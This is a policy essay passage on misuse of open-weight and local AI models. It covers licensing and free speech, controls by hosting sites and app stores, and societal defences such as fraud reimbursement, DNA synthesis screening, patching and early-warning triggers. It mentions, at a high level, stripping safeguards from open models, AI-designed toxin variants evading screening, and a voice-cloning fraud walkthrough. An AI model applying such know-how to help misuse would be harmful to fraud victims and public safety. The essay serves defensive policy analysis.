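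American policy on open-weight models has moved back and forth. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, dismissed earlier talk of a ban, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later he accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling American models, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations responded with a public letter against broad restrictions. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), argues that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and give Americans more control over it. Many of the signatories would also profit from open weights, since they sell chips, cloud services or products built on these models.

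### Free-speech limits on licensing

A US law requiring a licence to publish model weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops people from publishing something until an official approves it.

The closest precedent is the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit against the US government, which in the 1990s required a licence to publish encryption programs online. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling isn't binding. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

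Weights may be different from source code, because programmers can read code to learn how something works, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Researchers do, however, study and share weights to exchange ideas about AI. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

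The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film from being shown, and prove that the film is unprotected. For model weights, similar protections would mean published criteria, a short deadline and a right to a prompt hearing, so a secret framework with undefined terms would be a poor starting point for a compulsory licence.

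### The case for safer American open models

If a ban can't stop Chinese releases of open models, the United States could offer better ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that it build models that lack dangerous knowledge and have safeguards that are hard to remove. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met set performance and safety standards, and would pay only on delivery. Public agencies would prefer such models when buying AI. Companies with closed models could also sell other American developers the right to distil them.

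Hedlin adds that American open models would make it easier to propose safety standards to China. An agreement would bind both countries if both published advanced open models, but if only China did, an American proposal would look like an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. Uren supports a domestic alternative on more commercial grounds, arguing that American firms will otherwise keep choosing Chinese models. Congress has also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

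This plan would help ordinary users most. If phone makers and app developers adopted the safer models, millions of people would have fewer accidents, and someone acting on impulse would get less help. But a determined criminal could still choose an unsafe model of similar ability if one were available. American open models could also add to the danger, because other developers can learn from them and remove their safeguards or restore what was left out. The benefit against serious misuse therefore depends on whether safer models displace the dangerous ones or lead their developers to adopt the same methods.

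### Hosting sites, app stores and operating systems

Most people get models through a website, an app or whatever came with their phone, rather than directly from a developer. The companies that control these channels have some power to block a model.

| Company | What it can block | What it can't block |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting site | Downloads of a listed model and of copies it recognises | BitTorrent, other sites and private exchange |
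| Cloud company | Customers running a banned model on its servers | Home computers and foreign cloud companies |
| App store | Apps built for a harmful purpose or supplied with a banned model | Weights that users load into a general-purpose app |
| Phone operating-system maker | Harmful uses of built-in models, and unapproved apps on many phones | PCs and phones with modified software |
| PC operating-system maker | Known malicious programs, usually with a warning | Models that run in ordinary software, or on Linux |

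Hosting sites have the most direct control. All 6,644 models without safeguards that ThreatDown counted were on Hugging Face, so one company could have removed them. But when one site removes models, users often move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

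Staff at a model-hosting site must decide which models are harmful, and the site can easily miss a quantised or fine-tuned copy of one, just as a scanner on a device can. Legal liability would encourage sites to remove harmful models, but a small site that couldn't afford to check every upload might remove lawful ones too.

App stores matter mostly for phones. Apple allows iPhone apps only from its own store in most countries, so it can remove an app that makes fake nudes. Apple and Google both prohibit such apps, but enforcement has been patchy. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 47 of them in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. A chat app that lets users load their own weights is harder to judge, because the app itself is harmless and Apple or Google may never see the weights. The companies could require such apps to refuse models on a shared list.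 This would inconvenience casual users who wanted a listed model, but anyone could run the same file on a PC.

The operating-system maker has the most power over a phone's built-in model and over which apps the phone will run. In 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones would install only apps from developers who had verified their identity, starting in four countries in September 2026. This makes it easier to trace the distributor of a harmful app without examining how phone owners use it. Operating-system makers have less power over PCs, because owners expect to install what they like and can replace the operating system.

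These controls work best on people who want convenience. Someone who has to find a working BitTorrent link, trust an unknown file and set it up without help may give up, and anyone who persists risks installing malware. Determined offenders already go to such trouble, for example by privately exchanging models that generate child abuse images. A hosting site could also post a notice on a flawed model's page and contact downloaders who have accounts, in addition to any warnings from the programs that run models.

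## Making society harder to harm

Controls on devices and models will still leave some dangerous AI in the hands of people who want to misuse it. But attackers need more than a model. A fraudster also has to reach victims and collect their money, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and equipment. A government that can't keep capable models off home computers can still make it harder to meet these other needs. For example, a bank can stop a suspicious payment without knowing where the fraudster's model ran.

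### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI model to serious damage into five stages: a developer creates an ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on chips and on publishing model weights act on the first two stages. Societal adaptation means reducing the expected damage from an ability without changing the ability or how far it spreads. Climate policy is similarly divided between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

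Adaptation can act at each of the three later stages. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid some of these attacks by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can plant false documents on its servers so that a foreign buyer can't tell which stolen designs are real.

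Punishment counts as avoidance because the threat of it deters people beforehand. The threat may deter users of local models less, since they are harder to identify.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. They offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and make no claims about how well each would work, so the evidence for any particular measure has to come from elsewhere.

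### How much time defenders have

The AI policy researcher Toner wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in reply to the non-proliferation proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Toner uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between a frontier model showing a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available.

Toner objects that any given AI ability requires less and less computing power over time. A government can keep following the most advanced AI by watching the largest data centres, but to stop terrorists from getting AI help with an attack on the power grid, it has to watch ever smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

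Suppose a developer finds on 1 January 2027 that its new model can attack a company's network without human help. If small models lag by 6 to 12 months, home computers could run a similar model between July 2027 and January 2028. A well-prepared government might use the time like this:

| Period | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Repeat the developer's tests and privately warn hospitals, utilities and software companies |
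| February–March | Arrange for defenders to use the model to search their own software for flaws |
| April–June | Help organisations install fixes and rehearse their response to an attack |
| July–December | Test new small models for the ability and help organisations that are still behind |
| 2028 and later | Replace equipment that nobody can patch, bring new laws into force and train more specialists |

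The work in the last row takes longer than the buffer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, takes about three years from adoption to full effect. Governments therefore have to start this work before any model has shown the dangerous ability.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can wait before publishing weights, and better forecasts can give defenders an earlier start. If forecasters in the example had predicted the ability four months ahead, the shortest buffer would have grown from six months to ten.

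But the buffer can also end abruptly. Someone may discover a technique that makes models already on people's devices much better at hacking, in which case defenders would not have seen the ability in frontier models first. Toner also thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. If the general lag of 6 to 12 months applied to that ability, this buffer would be over by now, though small models' poor recall of facts may have extended it.

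### A voice-cloning fraud from laptop to bank

Suppose a fraudster finds a video of a young man on a social network and uses a small model on a laptop to copy his voice. The fraudster calls the man's grandmother, says in his voice that he has had an accident, and asks for £5,000. She sends the money to the account of an accomplice, who quickly moves it elsewhere.

The computing is so light that limits on hardware wouldn't help. Several other companies handle a step of the fraud, however, and each could interrupt it:

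| Step | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a voice sample | Social networks show videos only to friends by default | Many people want a public profile |
| Calling the victim | Phone companies confirm that callers may use the number displayed | The fraudster can use a genuine number |
| Convincing the victim | Families agree to call back on a known number | A frightened person may forget |
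| Sending the money | The bank delays unusual payments | Honest customers wait too |
| Moving the money on | Banks must report fraud to each other quickly, so that the receiving bank can freeze the account | The victim may not notice for days |
| Bearing the loss | Banks must reimburse the victim | The fraudster may still keep the money |

US phone companies already have to sign calls digitally to confirm the caller's right to use a number. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, from a number the caller had no right to use. The phone company Lingo had nevertheless given the calls the highest level of confirmation, and it later paid $1 million to settle the case. The system depends on every phone company checking its customers properly, and even then it confirms only that the caller has the right to use the number.

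Banks can act later, by delaying a payment, which may give the victim time to call a relative. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have good grounds to suspect fraud. The hard part is choosing which payments to hold. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, including 50 frauds, and its software flags 60% of frauds and 0.5% of honest payments. It would hold about 5,000 honest payments to catch 30 frauds. If it checked only large payments to new recipients, it might check 20,000 payments, including 40 of the frauds. It would then hold about 100 honest payments to catch 24 frauds.

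Victims who report fraud quickly can recover money that has already left their account. In 2023 the FBI tried to stop payments in about 3,000 fraud cases worth $758 million, and banks froze $538 million, or 71%. That rate applies only to cases where the FBI had a realistic chance to act. The frozen money was about 4% of the $12.5 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre that year.

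Britain also has the clearest evidence on reimbursement. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a payment within the UK, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in the cases covered. The rule gives banks a reason to stop fraud and to close accomplices' accounts.

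It is harder to show that the rule reduces fraud. The trade body UK Finance reported 8% fewer of these frauds in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but 12% higher losses. These figures don't show what would have happened without the rule. They also cover every kind of deception, from fake investments to romance scams, without identifying which frauds used a cloned voice.

### Screening orders for DNA

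Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Like other controls on materials, this screening works wherever the customer's AI model runs.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening programs by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Researchers who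 break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Similar chip controls work poorly for home computers, but there are far fewer benchtop synthesisers, and few people need one for everyday life.

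The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes experts who point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries about orders below the 50-nucleotide limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't cover synthesisers already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST may also lack the money for its new duties.

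Partial coverage is especially weak against someone who can choose a supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that include more than 80% of suppliers screening their orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen has no chance of being caught. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

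A law that covers every supplier would close this gap within the United States. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all suppliers that sell to US customers to screen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Major American suppliers support such a law, partly because it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks rules for access to the US market could also lead foreign suppliers to screen, without a treaty. In Europe, the Biotech Act would impose screening and reporting duties that extend to benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The act was still a proposal in April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

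AI can also make screening harder. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI design tools could alter known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After developers updated them, the programs still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Screening programs will therefore need regular updates.

### Installing fixes before attackers arrive

Repairing a software flaw stops every attacker from using it, wherever their AI model runs. AI has already made flaws much easier to find, and it can also help fix them. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

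In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that software security has adapted to a similar change before. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs became mainly defensive tools because software companies had better access to their own systems and the money to run the searches. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the next change to cause some difficulty, since schools, hospitals and power companies often lack the money to run such searches.

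Installing fixes is the slower part. Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and each month owners repair a third of those still vulnerable. After an eight-month buffer, about 39,000 would remain vulnerable. If owners repaired two-thirds each month, about 150 would. In practice, some machines never get a fix.

AI can help with patching by testing whether a fix would break something else and deciding which flaws are most urgent. But experts at a July 2025 meeting thought that organisational problems were holding this work back more than technical ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that security teams already received more alerts than they could handle, and that compliance rules and the cost of connecting new tools slowed them further. A patching programme for small hospitals would therefore need to pay for staff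 and spare equipment as well as access to a good model. For home devices, automatic updates handle most patching, as long as the manufacturer provides them.

Some participants expected attackers to respond to faster patching by deceiving people instead. A hospital with fully updated software can still lose money if an employee believes a cloned voice. If they are right, funding for patching would reduce attacks on software but make the fraud measures more important.

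### Forecasts, incident reports and response plans

Someone has to notice that a buffer has begun and decide how to use it. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for CNAS by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that the US government build the capacity to detect new AI abilities, change policy quickly and contain incidents. It also recommends that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, lead the technical work and that officials prepare plans for particular scenarios. Participants at the July 2025 meeting doubted that CAISI had enough staff for such a role.

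Forecasts are more useful when officials have agreed beforehand how to act on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, published in May 2026, recommends tracking a few early-warning indicators and linking them to decisions. For consumer devices, one indicator could be the furthest step reached in AISI's 32-step simulated attack by any model that fits on a 16 GB graphics card. The government could decide now to warn hospitals and send specialists to the least prepared once such a model reaches step 20. The much larger GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, so officials could also watch large open-weight models for an earlier signal.

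Such a trigger has to be set below a perfect test score, because tests can understate what a model can do and waiting for a perfect score would waste part of the buffer. An early trigger will sometimes cause a false alarm, which is acceptable for a warning or an exercise but less acceptable for an expensive emergency measure.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments require incident reports, which show whether the forecasts were right. For local models, the reports have to come from banks, hospitals, phone companies and police instead of AI companies. Most of these organisations won't know whether an attacker used AI, so a useful form would ask about things they can observe, such as how quickly the attack moved, how many people it targeted and whether police found a model on a seized computer. A central office could then look for patterns that no single bank or hospital would recognise.

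If a new reporting rule doubles the number of reported voice frauds, officials may also wrongly conclude that fraud itself has doubled. Asking the public the same survey questions every year would help them distinguish more fraud from better reporting.

When an attack succeeds, the response depends on people who may never have worked together. Egan and colleagues recommend regular exercises with AI companies, government agencies and non-profits, and a formal review after each serious incident. Exercises for attacks that use local models should assume that no company can switch the model off. Hospitals would need to practise working without their computers, and banks would need emergency contacts at the institutions where stolen money usually goes.

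### Slow progress, unfair burdens and one-sided attacks

Resilience takes a long time to build. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after its own deadline and expects it to take full effect in October 2027, about 26 months after that deadline. The 26-month delay is more than twice the longest lag in the calendar example. Delay is less damaging for measures that are also useful against other threats, since better patching stops ordinary criminals and disease monitoring helps with natural outbreaks. Governments can justify these measures even if they are unsure how dangerous local AI will become.

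Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments still neglect resilience measures. These require laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. But a government that has failed to do this for decades may not manage it within a buffer of a few months. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, stresses that AI can develop abilities its makers didn't foresee. Defenders can't prepare specifically for an ability they don't expect, although backups and trained emergency teams help in many kinds of crisis.

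Companies pay for their own security, but much of the benefit goes to others, so many spend too little. Liability rules, insurance and government purchasing standards could change this by making careless companies pay more. Fines don't help small organisations, such as rural hospitals, hire the staff they need to install updates, so these organisations may need subsidies.

Some measures also place the burden on victims. Telling people to recognise cloned voices is unfair and ineffective when the fakes are convincing, whereas reimbursement moves the cost to banks, which can do more to prevent the fraud. Fake nudes are harder to deal with. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the victim usually has to find the images and ask. Platforms could reduce this work by automatically blocking copies of images they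 have already removed, but this would not stop people from sharing copies privately.

Adaptation is weakest when an attack is much easier than any defence. Someone might release a pathogen despite screening and controls on materials. Protective equipment, faster vaccine production and early detection would then limit the damage. If infections double every four days, for example, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding when there are one-eighth as many cases. But these measures can't prevent the first deaths, and a fast-spreading disease could still overwhelm them.

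Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of such abilities, provided that governments use the extra time to prepare. Withholding a model that could help someone make a pathogen might give hospitals another year to stockpile masks, but the delay would achieve little if they bought none.
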